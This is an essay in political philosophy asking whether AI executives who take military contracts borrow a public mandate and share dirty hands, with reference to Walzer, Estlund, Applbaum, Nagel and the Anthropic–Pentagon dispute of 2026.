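AI executives are unelected and, apart from the few who hold reserve commissions, are not public officials. But generals, tax inspectors and spies are unelected too, and most people accept that they act for the public because someone with the authority to appoint them did so. If appointment is enough for a general, a contract with the general's department might be enough for a company. An executive who argues this way is claiming a borrowed mandate, a public mandate that a private person claims because she works for or with the state.

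### From the voter to the executive

The argument is strongest as a chain:

1. Voters elect the President and Congress. The Constitution makes the President commander in chief and gives Congress control of military spending.
2. Congress establishes and funds the Pentagon by law, and the President chooses and directs the people who run it.
3. The Pentagon decides that it needs something, such as a model that can sort through intercepted documents, and signs a contract with a firm.
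4. The firm's chief executive puts her engineers on the job.

At each step, someone with public authority passes part of it on for a particular purpose and under certain conditions. In his paper on accountability and moral pollution, de Wijze describes all political power in a democracy as authority that citizens delegate and for which politicians must always answer to them. On this view, the executive holds delegated public authority just as the defence secretary does, but at the end of the chain.

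In *The Institutional Laundry*, Kirby (2023) uses a test from the law of agency to determine when a delegated act counts as the act of the person who delegated it. The person delegating (the "principal") must consent to the relationship, have control over the person acting on their behalf (the "agent"), and give the agent instructions. If the agent does wrong while staying within those instructions, the law can treat the wrong as the principal's own, so the principal shares the blame as well as the financial liability.

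A defence contract seems to meet the test. The Pentagon agrees to the relationship, it can reject the work or end the contract, and the contract sets out what the Pentagon wants. The link between voters and politicians is harder to fit to the test. Kirby himself notes that individual citizens never consented to the arrangement, and that elections look more like chances to replace the people in charge than like binding instructions. He sets these doubts aside for the sake of argument. An executive could use them to claim that if such a loose relationship gives a president a mandate, a signed contract ought to pass some of that mandate on.

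Kirby's main example also helps her, though he uses it for a different purpose and never suggests that companies have mandates. In 2007 Guatemala and the United Nations set up a commission (CICIG) to help prosecute criminal networks with links to the state. In 2017 its head was Iván Velásquez, a Colombian judge whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed. Kirby assumes that the commission acted on behalf of the Guatemalan public, and this seems right, even though Velásquez was a foreigner whom Guatemalans had not elected. So a person can act for a public without holding a post in its government.

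The commission had more than a contract, however. It worked under a published agreement that set out its purpose and powers, placed it under the Guatemalan constitution, and lapsed unless the country's president renewed it every two years. Guatemalans could find out what the commission was for, and 70 per cent of them had confidence in it in 2017.

### The executive beside Walzer's politician

Walzer's politician acts in other people's name, rules over them, and uses violence. An AI executive has a fair claim to be acting in other people's name while her company is working on a government contract. When US Central Command used Anthropic's model in the bombardment of Iran, the company was contributing to something the United States was doing as a country. But the same executive spends most of her time serving paying customers and investors, as one of Walzer's entrepreneurs would. A contractor's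 claim to serve everyone is at least as suspect as a politician's.

An AI executive does not rule over anyone in Walzer's sense, since she cannot tax people or forbid them to do things. The closest she comes is deciding which requests her model will refuse, and on a military network those refusals restrict officers rather than the public. She supplies the armed forces but does not use violence herself.

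This resemblance is weaker than the executives' language about defending democracy suggests, but that need not defeat her case, because a person can have a mandate without all three marks. A clerk who summarises reports at an intelligence agency rules nobody and hurts nobody, yet he plainly works in the public's name because somebody with authority assigned him the work. The executive says that her work was assigned in the same way.

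The comparison with the clerk works less well when the executive negotiates with the agency. Unlike the clerk, a laboratory can tell the agency which of its reports it is willing to summarise, or threaten to take its skills to a competitor. An executive who wants to be treated like the clerk would have to accept direction as he does, and the leading laboratories have been unwilling to go that far, sometimes for good reasons.

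### If the public shares the dirt

Hollis, Thompson and the other philosophers who think that citizens share responsibility for their politicians' wrongs were writing about voters and politicians. But if citizens share that responsibility because politicians act with the public's authority, they might also share responsibility for the wrongs of a contractor who acts with some of the same authority.

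*Dirty Hands and the Complicity of the Democratic Public* (Archard 2013) argues that a public that authorises politicians to act in its name can share in their dirty hands. Archard writes, in a passage quoted by de Wijze, that "their actions are also and in the last analysis our own". The public's hands are less dirty than the politicians', because politicians choose for themselves, can choose badly, and are closer to the act.

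Applied to a contractor, this would mean that the public is responsible for what she does within the terms of her contract, but she would still be responsible too. Archard's two reasons for giving politicians the larger share also support opposite conclusions about her. She is further from an air strike than the officer who orders it, but she is freer than he is, since nobody ordered her to bid for the work.

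Miriam Thalos goes further. In her view, as described in *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* (Nick 2019), politicians who act in good faith and within their mandate are instruments of the citizens who authorised them. The citizens bear the moral responsibility, and the politicians are left only with the feeling of being dirty. A contractor would then be an instrument of those politicians and would bear little or no moral responsibility.

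If responsibility really has passed to the public, the executive has no wrong of her own to admit, so she is assigning the blame to others rather than pleading dirty hands in Walzer's sense. The idea that responsibility passes to the public also doesn't suit companies that bargain over terms, as Anthropic did until its talks with the Pentagon collapsed. Nick thinks it is unrealistic even for politicians, given how complicated democratic decisions are.

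De Wijze relies on consent instead. As Nick reports the argument, politicians with dirty hands do wrong in the interest of their citizens, for the public good and not for personal gain, and citizens rightly expect protection even when every available option has a moral cost. De Wijze concludes that citizens have implicitly consented and that all of them, including those who voted for somebody else, share the responsibility equally, although the politician bears more than any of them.

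Part of this argument extends easily to executives. People who expect their government to protect them presumably expect it to buy things from companies, since hardly anyone thinks the army should build its own trucks. The condition about personal gain is harder to apply. Politicians gain from office too, and AI companies have so far received little from the Pentagon compared with their other revenue, so the condition doesn't rule executives out. But it does mean their motives need more checking than a minister's would.

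The larger difficulty is that citizens consent, if they do, to decisions by officials who have a duty to protect them. That doesn't mean they also consent to a company's judgement of what protection requires. Nick objects that de Wijze treats all citizens alike and doesn't show clearly enough how each of them is connected to the politician's act. She would ask what each person contributed and could have known, which seems fairer. Hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, and it would be strange to tell them that they had consented to that work because they want protection as much as anyone.

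Kirby argues against the idea that the public normally shares in officials' dirty hands. In January 2017 the Guatemalan commission found evidence that the son and the brother of President Jimmy Morales had misappropriated about $14,000. The sum was small compared with those in the commission's other cases, but investigating would give Morales a reason to close the commission, and dropping the matter would break its promise to stay out of politics.

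Kirby imagines two ways in which Velásquez could have dropped the case. He could have persuaded his senior colleagues to change the policy secretly, which would have dirtied the commission's hands and perhaps the Guatemalan public's as well. Or he could have left the policy as it was and quietly stalled the investigation himself. He would then have acted outside the authority the commission gave him, and only his own hands would have been dirty. Kirby calls this laundering, because the public benefits while its hands stay clean.

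It would fail if the commission found out and did not discipline him, because that would be approving his act after the event, which lawyers call ratification. It would also fail if the commission had been negligent in choosing or supervising him. In reality, Velásquez went ahead with the investigation, Morales refused to renew the commission's mandate, and Velásquez had to flee the country.

A contractor adds another institution to Kirby's chain, and its executive's authority can be much narrower than her customer's. Suppose the Pentagon may lawfully use an unfinished targeting model in an emergency, but its contract with the firm allows delivery only after testing. If the executive delivers the model early on her own initiative, she is responsible for the wrong. Officials who then learn what she did and keep quiet because the model is useful share that responsibility.

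Kirby's account raises another problem for the borrowed mandate. He thinks the most admirable thing Velásquez could have done was to break his own institution's rules for its sake and then take the blame. An executive who did something comparable might dirty her hands, but she would do so by stepping outside her mandate. A mandate would cover the wrong itself only if officials knowingly chose that wrong and instructed her to carry it out. She could still have dirty hands then, but the officials would have made the hardest part of the decision.

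### Three decisions

An executive's work for the government involves many decisions, and the chain of public authority covers some better than others. Three decisions that the head of a large laboratory might face illustrate the difference.

| Decision | Who authorised it | Within what limits | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a model for classified intelligence analysis | The Pentagon or an intelligence agency, by contract | The contract, and the laws on surveillance and secrecy | The agency can end the contract, and Congress can cut off the money |
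| Relax the model's refusals for a military customer | The company, perhaps at the customer's request | Whatever the two sides agreed, which may be secret | The company can change the model, and the customer can ask for that or go elsewhere |
| Train a more dangerous model to stay ahead of China | The company | General law and the company's own safety policy | The company, unless the government steps in under existing law or a new one |

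The argument that executives get a public mandate from the government is strongest when they supply the model. If an analyst relies on the model and suspects the wrong person as a result, the executive can truthfully say that officials with the right to request the work asked her for it. She may still have built the model badly, but that is a separate complaint.

The case is weakest when the work is secret. Dennis Thompson, Kirby notes, is cautious about attributing secret acts to citizens who could not control them. Most of the other writers, including Archard, Thalos and de Wijze, think that authorising the officials in advance is enough. Classified work is still under some democratic control, because congressional committees oversee the intelligence agencies. The strength of the mandate therefore depends on how much those committees know about the contract, and the Brennan Center's complaint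 that Congress lacks basic information about military AI is a reason for concern.

Whether a government mandate covers relaxing a model's refusals depends on which refusals. On Kirby's account, an agent's authority includes whatever is reasonably necessary or incidental to the instructions, and is presumed not to include breaking the law. Getting a model to summarise secret cables is incidental to intelligence work. But an agreement to supply a model for summarising documents would not cover helping to choose targets, which is a different activity.

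Even a clear request may leave the main decision with the company. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", and OpenAI says that it rejected the phrase. If that is right, the company made the final decision about how its model would behave. If it had accepted, the government would have authorised some reduction in refusals, but the company's engineers would probably have decided how low "minimal" was and for which requests. The executive has a mandate for those choices only so far as an official made them, or at least understood and approved them.

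As far as outsiders can tell, no government instruction covers training a more dangerous model. The 2025 contracts require the laboratories to give the Pentagon access to their best models. An executive could argue that improving those models is part of keeping that promise, but a company can provide its best existing model without building a more dangerous one. The contracts are also too small to pay for much of the training.

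She might reply that the law allows her to train the model and that the government could have stopped her, but permission is not a mandate. The owner of a legal casino also has permission, and the state could close his casino, but he does not run it on the nation's behalf.

The executive's underlying argument is that if her company doesn't build the model, a worse actor will. Nick considers a public official who says that someone else would have done something even worse. She classes this as a justification, not an excuse, and thinks it can describe a real case of dirty hands. The executive's argument is therefore worth considering, but the founder of a company with no government customers could make the same argument, so it is no evidence of a mandate.

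### The objection about scope

Critics can generalise from the third decision. A contract covers a service, but much of the danger people fear from AI comes from the decision to keep building stronger systems. If no contract covers that decision, government work gives executives a mandate only for the services they sell, which are the part of their business that needs one least.

The best reply is that ministers' mandates are vague too. Voters never approve a particular missile or spying programme, and they often disagree about what they elected someone to do. Nick's account of political representation supports this. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament should serve the interest of the whole nation, not merely theirs. The *Federalist Papers* predict that representatives will fight for local interests and that those interests will balance out. Other writers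 say representatives should serve their party.

The political theorist Hannah Pitkin used the term "mandate-independence controversy" for the long dispute about whether a representative should do what people want or what is good for them. Nick concludes that politicians need considerable leeway, if only because they have to negotiate with one another. If a mandate this loose can cover a minister who starts a risky weapons programme, a contract to improve "military advantage" might cover an executive who trains a risky model.

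This reply is good, but it leaves out where the leeway comes from. On Kirby's account, the public gives its widest authority to institutions, which then give narrower authority to the individuals who serve them. A department may have a broad duty to defend the country without passing that whole duty to each supplier.

Pitkin also argues that representatives need not always obey the people they represent, but must take their wishes into account and have a reason for going against those wishes. A chief executive owes explanations to her board and investors. Some executives also explain themselves to the public at length, but nothing in their position requires it.

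Nick's view of leeway is a stronger objection to the reply than either of these points. When politicians plead that they were only acting for their citizens, Nick thinks this excuses them very little, because they have so much freedom to decide what the citizens' interest is and how to pursue it. The same must apply to executives, so only a narrow mandate would lighten their responsibility. If a mandate is loose enough to let an executive decide whether to build a more dangerous model, she cannot also say that the decision was the public's.

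A government could close the gap by commissioning the dangerous work directly. During the Second World War, the US Army asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plant that made plutonium for the first atomic bombs. DuPont did it for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant, decided what it was for, and could have shut it down. Whether or not the bomb was justified, DuPont's executives had a much better claim to be doing the public's work than an executive whose company trains a model for general sale and also licenses it to the Pentagon.

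Among the AI contracts, the closest thing to a public mandate is the disputed OpenAI document that lists "OpenAI Mission Models". A signed order of that kind would support a mandate to build those models, but not the company's next general-purpose system.

### Endorsement outside the contracts

Perhaps an executive's mandate comes from the country's political leaders rather than from her company's contracts. She could argue that these leaders have endorsed the race with China so openly that her company competes with their approval, whatever the contracts cover.

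An executive who claims a public mandate can cite President Trump's election and policies. He won in 2024 on a platform that promised to support AI development. In January 2025 he signed an executive order that made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and he has since refused to slow the technology down. About eight months after the election, his administration was awarding contracts to AI laboratories.

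On 4 October 2026, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). An elected president can speak for the country in a way that no chief executive can, so his support gives the executives some claim to a public mandate.

It is less clear how much presidential encouragement counts for. Presidents encourage many private activities, such as buying a home or starting a business, without making the people who do them agents of the state. Encouragement doesn't involve the control and instructions that Kirby's test requires. Neither does the accord that six technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026, because it is voluntary. If the new body began to tell the companies which systems to build and which to leave alone, their executives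 would have a much stronger claim to a public mandate.

Ratification does not fill the gap, even though the government knows that the laboratories are training stronger models and praises the work. Ratification applies when an agent has exceeded her instructions while acting for a principal, but a company that trained a model for its own customers was not acting for the government.

The endorsement is also less independent than it looks. Nick, following Thompson, points out that advisers can shape a decision by how they frame the options and weigh each argument, and that they share responsibility when they do. The laboratories are such advisers, since their 2025 contracts provide for them to brief the Pentagon. Officials have their own intelligence on China and may well have concluded without help that there is a race. Still, an executive who helped persuade the government of this cannot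 treat its agreement as independent authority for taking part.

Opinion polls could support an executive's claim to a public mandate under only one of the theories above. De Wijze's implied consent depends on what citizens expect of those who protect them, so it would matter whether most Americans expected AI companies to build dangerous systems on their behalf or were appalled by the idea. But de Wijze also holds that citizens in a democracy give politicians political authority through some form of voting. A favourable poll would therefore not give the companies a mandate, though it would make it easier for a politician to give them one.

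That leaves Congress, which could settle the matter by passing a law. It funds the military, including the offices that buy AI, and this funding does support the first of the three decisions. But it has not given any laboratory the task of staying ahead of China. In July 2025, in one of its few direct votes on how much freedom the industry should have, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. That vote was about state powers, not the race with China, but it gives little sign that senators want to let the companies proceed as they like.

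Congress's failure to stop the laboratories is at best weak evidence that it approves of their work, because legislatures fail to act for many reasons, including disagreement and lack of time. Those who think executives borrow a public mandate from the government could argue that Congress knows what the laboratories are doing and has chosen not to stop them, but Senator Warren complained to the Pentagon that members did not know the facts. If she is right, inaction is even weaker evidence of approval.

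## The view that the government decides and the firm only supplies

Perhaps an AI executive needs no mandate because she makes no public decisions. The government decides how the military uses AI, within the law, and her company is a supplier like the firms that sell the army trucks. Pentagon officials took this position in their dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. Sam Altman, whose company was competing with Anthropic for the work, largely agreed with them.

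### What the officials and Altman argue

When Anthropic demanded bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Congress, the president and government agencies make the rules, and that no company may add its own. "That is not democratic," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). In a post on X reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

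Michael wants models to have safeguards. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use* (2026), he asks for guardrails that suppliers have tuned to lawful military work. He told Pirate Wires that when he took over the Pentagon's AI portfolio, he found 25 pages of things he could not do, including using Anthropic's AI to plan missile strikes. It is fair for an official to object when he may not use his planning tool to plan strikes.

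Altman made his version of the argument in a question session on X, the weekend after he signed with the Pentagon. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he wanted "a democratically elected government" to prevail over "unelected private companies". The following Tuesday he told his staff that operational decisions rest entirely with the military, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). TechRadar's *'Find a way to work together'* reports that he later said the most important national-security decisions belong to an elected process and the people it appoints, not to him.

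The argument could be right, but it served the interests of everyone who made it. Michael and Hegseth wanted fewer restrictions, and Altman was defending a deal he had signed hours after the government blacklisted a rival. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman admitted the deal looked bad.

### Why the government should decide

People who oppose a war can vote against the president who started it but not against Altman. If chief executives chose which lawful missions could go ahead, national defence would depend partly on a few people whom only boards and investors can remove. This would be a problem even if their judgement were better than the president's. One executive might refuse to help with surveillance that many citizens also dislike, but another could use the same power to stop the army from defending an ally where he had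 no customers.

Hegseth's word "veto" is still an exaggeration, because a company that declines a task stops the military from using one product for it, and the military can do the task some other way. The charge was stronger in February 2026, when Claude was the only leading language model cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks, as DefenseScoop noted. A sole supplier's restriction can work like a veto until the military has a second supplier. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but a weaker reason to forbid any of them to set conditions.

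Michael also worries about speed. He says a hypersonic missile from China might leave 90 seconds to shoot it down, and an officer should not have to spend that time reading a supplier's terms of service. However, the government and the supplier can settle those terms long before an attack.

A single standard of lawful use would also treat suppliers equally. Officers would not have to learn different rules for each company's model, and companies with more bargaining power could not win better terms. But the Pentagon has not kept to a single standard. Within days of signing, Altman announced that OpenAI was working with the department on additions to the agreement. These would bar domestic surveillance of Americans and keep intelligence agencies such as the NSA from relying on the company's services, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026). These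 limits may differ in detail from those Anthropic wanted, but if the department negotiates them with one supplier, it can hardly argue that limits are undemocratic in principle.

### When following orders is right

Philosophers have asked when someone who carries out another person's decision may defer to that person's judgement. David Estlund's *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) begins with a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and knows that the jury convicted an innocent man, although the trial was fair and the jurors were honest. Jason could let the prisoner escape without anyone knowing he did it on purpose. Estlund thinks Jason should keep the man locked up, because a responsible process has dealt with the question of guilt and his private verdict should not replace the jury's.

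The process has to aim at the truth. Estlund imagines citizens who vote to jail whomever they would like to see in prison. Everyone gets one vote, including the defendant, so the procedure is fair, but it gives the jailer no reason to lock anybody up. Jason is justified because the court made an honest and competent effort to punish only the guilty. Estlund calls this the honest mistake standard.

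Estlund applies the same reasoning to soldiers. If a democracy has openly and competently debated whether a war is just, and has reached the wrong answer in good faith, a soldier who disagrees should normally still fight. This does not excuse the Nazi officials who pleaded at Nuremberg that they were following orders, since they had no reason to think that anyone above them was looking after justice. Even after a good process, an order has no authority if it is not close to what would be just on a reasonable view of the facts. Estlund says that Jason must never torture a prisoner, whoever tells him to.

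In *The Weight of Authority in War*, Estlund (2025) argues that a killing can wrong the victim without being a wrong by the soldier who carried it out, because the wrong may belong to the state that gave the order. He admits that this "intuitively rankles", but thinks the opposing view has problems too. The deference view needs something like this claim to put the whole wrong on the official.

One of Estlund's examples fits this view well. Officials order soldiers to keep prisoners awake for 24 hours, hoping to get information that might save lives. If the order is mildly unjust, the officials are to blame, but the soldiers may still have a duty to obey it. If the officials were nonetheless right to give it, this would be a small case of dirty hands in which only the officials' hands are dirty.

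Estlund is mostly concerned with authorities that make honest mistakes, whereas Walzer's politician knows that torture is wrong and orders it anyway. Estlund's argument therefore covers good-faith errors and slight wrongs, but it stops applying at about the point where dirty hands become a serious matter. Venezia and Sánchez Brígido (2023) also argue, in *Between Traditionalism and Revisionism*, that Estlund does not adequately distinguish the seriously wrong orders that bind soldiers from those that do not.

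### Public roles and their limits

In *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (Nagel 1978), the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why officials may do things that private people may not. His example is taxation. A poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint commits robbery, but a government may tax the rich man and give some of the money to the poor one. Nagel thinks that morality applies to institutions directly, and that a system of redistributive taxation could not be built out of acts that are permissible for individuals. In his view, institutions may give more weight to results than a private person may, provided that they treat people impartially.

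Public institutions also divide moral responsibilities. The courts protect individual rights, so other agencies can concentrate on results within the limits the courts set. A supplier could say that she is part of the same division, building good tools while Congress and the courts decide what is lawful.

Nagel warns that people in specialised jobs easily mistake the limits of the job for the limits of morality, and that someone whose superiors ask him to take part in a judicial murder or a war of aggression has to refuse. Signing a contract does not give a person a duty to do just anything, as Nagel illustrates with a Mafia hit man. He accepts that a bad institution can bear some of the responsibility of the people who work in it, but this excuse becomes less plausible the more power and independence a person has. The head of a large AI laboratory has far more of both than an infantryman,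 and probably more than many of the officials she says she defers to.

Officials accept strict limits on private gain in exchange for their freedom to act, so the public is more forgiving of them. Nagel thinks these limits only seem to clear them of what they do in office. A chief executive has not accepted even these limits, since she may legally grow rich from the work. Nagel extends his account, to some degree, to universities, political parties, charities and revolutionary movements, but he does not mention companies.

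### Is a contractor like a soldier?

The soldiers in Estlund's argument have volunteered and agreed to obey their superiors, whereas a company agrees only to the terms of a contract, which it can usually turn down.

On Estlund's view, a jailer may resign with due notice but may not rig the system. Estlund also doubts that the jailer may resign on the spot to avoid carrying out one punishment, because his replacement could do the same, and then nobody would have a duty to carry out the sentence. A company that finishes its contract and gives the Pentagon time to find another supplier is like the jailer who gives notice. If it secretly trained its model to fail during strikes it disapproved of, it would be more like an executioner who rigs the switch. But a company that rules out certain uses before it signs is more like someone who never applied for the job. Estlund's argument therefore gives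 suppliers a strong reason not to sabotage the military, but not a duty to sell to it.

A laboratory also knows things that a soldier does not. One of Estlund's 2025 conditions is that the authority has already taken account of any relevant evidence available to the person under its command. A laboratory that knows how often its model mistakes a van for a missile launcher may well have evidence the Pentagon lacks. Before its executives leave a decision to officials, they have to tell the officials what they know and make sure the officials understand it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a related point to DefenseScoop, after reports that Anthropic had asked how US forces used Claude in capturing the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. She said that AI fails in unpredictable ways, and that asking what the military is trying to do with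 it is different from dictating the rules.

Dissent also matters to Estlund because he thinks open and often adversarial argument gives a state's decision for war its authority over soldiers, so a government that punishes its critics weakens its claim to be obeyed. MeriTalk reported that a federal judge found in August 2026 that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. But an appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company in September, according to Freedom Bunker (2026).

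### Whose hands get dirty

If the firm is only a supplier, any dirty hands are the official's. Suppose a commander uses an AI model to plan a strike on an arms depot. He knows the strike will kill families who live next door, but he orders it because the weapons would kill many more people. He may have chosen correctly and still owe the survivors acknowledgement and compensation. The executive who supplied the model would owe them no more than the maker of the aircraft used in the strike does.

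An AI executive who takes this view would also have to stop presenting herself as carrying the weight of national defence, a claim most aircraft makers do not make.

### Lawful and permissible

Governments can pass cruel laws by a proper vote, and a use of AI that breaks no law may still be wrong. Michael points out that the rules on surveillance have gone through the democratic process. On Estlund's account, that matters a good deal if the process was a serious attempt to get the answer right, but a majority can also vote simply for what it wants.

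Altman does not rely on the law alone either. In the same question session he promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". Judges normally decide whether a statute is constitutional, so a company that refuses before they have ruled is acting on its own reading, even if it argues that an unconstitutional statute is not really law. The promise is sensible, and it is the same kind of refusal Anthropic made in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (Anthropic 2026), which offered to support every lawful national-security use except two.

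In March, Altman said that "the government is supposed to be more powerful than private companies". Gizmodo's headline was *Sam Altman Says 'Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.' Which Government?* Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, is the extreme case of a man who never asked that question. He worked for Louis XVI, then beheaded him for the Revolution, and went on to execute each defeated faction in turn. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum uses Sanson as his main example in *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum 2000), where he argues that a professional role ordinarily cannot make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong.

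Applbaum calls one version of the puzzle the problem of hired hands. How can something that would be wrong for a person to do for herself become her duty when a client asks for it? Her promise to the client does not explain the duty, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. Some professionals respond by renaming the act, so that a lawyer's lie becomes zealous advocacy. Applbaum replies that the new description does not make the old one false. An executive who says that she "supports lawful operations" may be describing her work accurately, but if she knows that one of those operations is the bombing of a village for revenge, she is also helping to bomb it.

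Applbaum also separates what an institution may allow from what a person within it may do. Congress might be right to let the Pentagon use AI for any lawful purpose, since a list of exceptions could be impossible to write well. It might still be wrong for a company to help with some of those purposes.

Sanson has a good reply in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the book, *Session 26: Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"*. If he refused the executions he thought unjust, he would be carrying out the others because he personally condemned the prisoners, which would make him an assassin. Similarly, a company that vetted every military operation would be endorsing the ones it let through. This is a real reason for a supplier to stay out of day-to-day decisions. But his critic in the notes, the writer Mercier, asks only that he sometimes decline to kill when his office requires it, and a company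 can likewise rule out two uses without judging the rest.

### What the company puts into the model

The comparison with trucks also leaves out how much a company decides before it delivers anything. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that Michael objected on CNBC to a supplier whose policy preference "is baked into the model". He meant this as a reason to keep Anthropic out, but no laboratory can build a model without choosing how it will behave, and removing its refusals is one of those choices. Engineers also decide what data the model is trained on, how readily it identifies someone as a combatant, and whether it reports its uncertainty to the officer.

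Hegseth said in January 2026 that he wanted military AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to PBS. But a contract that merely permits any lawful use leaves most choices about a model's constraints with the company, and OpenAI has openly kept some of them. Altman told employees that the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use in the world, Fortune (2026) reported. So OpenAI leaves military operations to the military but still has a say in what the military can do with its models.

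### A dilemma about discretion

An executive who defends her government work as a case of dirty hands faces a dilemma. If she has no discretion and only does what officials ask, she makes no tragic choice, and the official has the dirty hands. If she has discretion and uses it to do something terrible because she thinks it necessary, she is acting on her own judgement, beyond what the public authorised.

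The claim that the government decides is too simple, because an AI executive can nearly always refuse to supply. Suppose she expects her model to misidentify some civilians, but also expects the military to use a worse one if she refuses. Supplying it could be a tragic choice, but she would be making that defence as a private person, and the government contract would only be the reason she faced the choice.

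The second half is also flawed. Officials routinely use discretion without exceeding their mandates. A police officer decides whether to make an arrest, and a general decides which road to take. Applbaum thinks that an official should be neither an obedient servant nor a "catch-me-if-you-can entrepreneur" who does whatever he can get away with. If officials can use their judgement within limits, it seems arbitrary to say that contractors never can.

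Suppose the Pentagon asks a company to decide how certain a drone-defence system must be before it opens fire. It gives the company a range, tells it to weigh the danger to troops against the danger to civilian aircraft, and has officers review the result. The executive chooses a setting, knowing that over a long war it will probably lead to an innocent person's death. She has made a tragic choice within the task that officials gave her.

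Officials can hand a choice to a company, but only if they know they are doing so, set the limits of that choice and can take it back. The officials' own discretion is similar, because somebody else sets its limits. But the company sets its own limits for many of the disputed decisions, including which uses to refuse and whether to build a more powerful model. The dilemma therefore applies to most of what a laboratory's critics worry about, though not to everything the laboratory does under contract.

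The dilemma also doesn't apply to an executive who refuses. She would need a mandate only if she did something to other people in the public's name. When Amodei wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's terms, as Breaking Defense reported, he was claiming no more authority than any citizen who turns down a job. His refusal could still have been a mistake, and he would be responsible if it left soldiers without protection that nobody else could provide.

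## Views on which a public mandate is not what matters

Some philosophers think a public mandate is not the main issue, even for an executive who accepts military work. Zaibert argues that anyone can get dirty hands, so an executive can get them with or without a government contract. Writers on complicity, meaning responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong, think the executive usually has a different problem from Walzer's politician, one that a mandate would not solve.

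### Dirty hands outside politics

Zaibert came to dirty hands from the philosophy of punishment, where he thinks theorists make a similar mistake by writing almost entirely about courts and prisons, although people also punish friends and relatives. Someone who learns from a friend's diary that she has done something horrible has to ask, as a judge would, whether punishment would teach her anything, deter her or give her what she deserves. The question is simpler than in court, because the friend cannot ask for a mistrial on the ground that somebody read her diary. In the same way, Zaibert thinks, worries about legitimacy and state power make the problem of dirty hands harder to see in politics.

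Zaibert finds support in Walzer's own article, which opens by asking whether "a man", who could be anyone, can ever face a choice between two wrong acts. Walzer only later settles on politicians, whom he sets apart because they act in other people's name, rule over them and use violence. Zaibert replies that people also act for others, enjoy power and are dangerous outside politics.

His most detailed reply concerns the pleasures of ruling. Walzer says politicians have, or pretend to have, a confidence in their own judgement that would be presumptuous in anyone. If politicians had this confidence before entering politics, it does not distinguish politics from the rest of life, and if they acquired it in office, it cannot explain why decent people accept the risks of a political career.

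Zaibert imagines a private person who tortures somebody herself, for reasons as good as Walzer's politician has. A defender of Walzer might reply that she became a politician when she decided to torture, since she was acting on other people's behalf. But that would make dirty hands political by definition, and the claim that they belong to politics would be trivial.

Zaibert's weakest reply is the one about acting in other people's name. A lawyer or a trade-union negotiator acts for others, but only for people who have hired the lawyer or joined the union. Walzer's politician claims to act for everyone, including the people who voted against him. Zaibert shows that a person can have dirty hands without claiming to act for everyone, but he does not show that this difference is unimportant. It still bears on whether an executive may commit a whole country to something.

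He accepts that politicians may face these choices more often and with more at stake, but he thinks this does not change the nature of the problem.

### The supposed right to stay clean

Walzer thought that ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. Zaibert denies that this right exists. People can normally choose whether to exercise a right, such as the right to sell a car or grow a beard, but taking or refusing such a position doesn't seem optional in that way. Someone with no good reason to take the position has something closer to a duty to stay out of it. Someone with a good reason, because the terrible act is the best way to prevent something worse, has something closer to a duty to take it.

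He also thinks Walzer's comparison with the legal right against self-incrimination fails. That right exists because the state is so much stronger than a suspect, and no such imbalance generally exists between private people. Confessing can also be admirable in itself, unlike harming somebody.

On Zaibert's view, an executive who refuses military work can be open to criticism. Amodei could deserve it for turning down the Pentagon's terms if supplying the model would have prevented a much greater evil. The view doesn't do much to justify an executive who is eager for military work either, because she has to show that the harm her company does is the best way to prevent something worse, and fear of what a competitor might do is rarely enough to show that.

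However, in a footnote Zaibert sets aside cases in which a person's reasons are mixed or hard to assess, and most decisions about military AI are like that. He also does not say enough about the difference between avoiding a position and refusing to act once in it. A doctor who comes across a car crash should not walk past, but nobody blames her for choosing dermatology over the ambulance service. People who are still deciding whether to work on military AI probably have some version of Walzer's right.

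### Rumkowski and Czerniakow

The Nazis made Chaim Rumkowski the "Elder of the Jews" in the ghetto at Lodz, in occupied Poland. He worked closely with them, ruled the ghetto harshly and deported people to places he had reason to think were even worse. He claimed he was saving as many innocent people as he could. Adam Czerniakow, who held the same position in Warsaw, killed himself when the Nazis ordered him to help deport Jewish children. Rumkowski thought Czerniakow's death had achieved nothing, and boasted that he was strong enough to do what was necessary.

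Lodz was the last ghetto the Nazis liquidated, and Zaibert thinks Rumkowski's conduct was probably part of the reason. If the war had ended a few months earlier, people might have credited him with saving thousands of lives. Instead the Nazis murdered him along with most of the people he had ruled. Historians have called him everything from a collaborator to a hero. Zaibert does not try to settle how to judge him or whether Czerniakow chose better.

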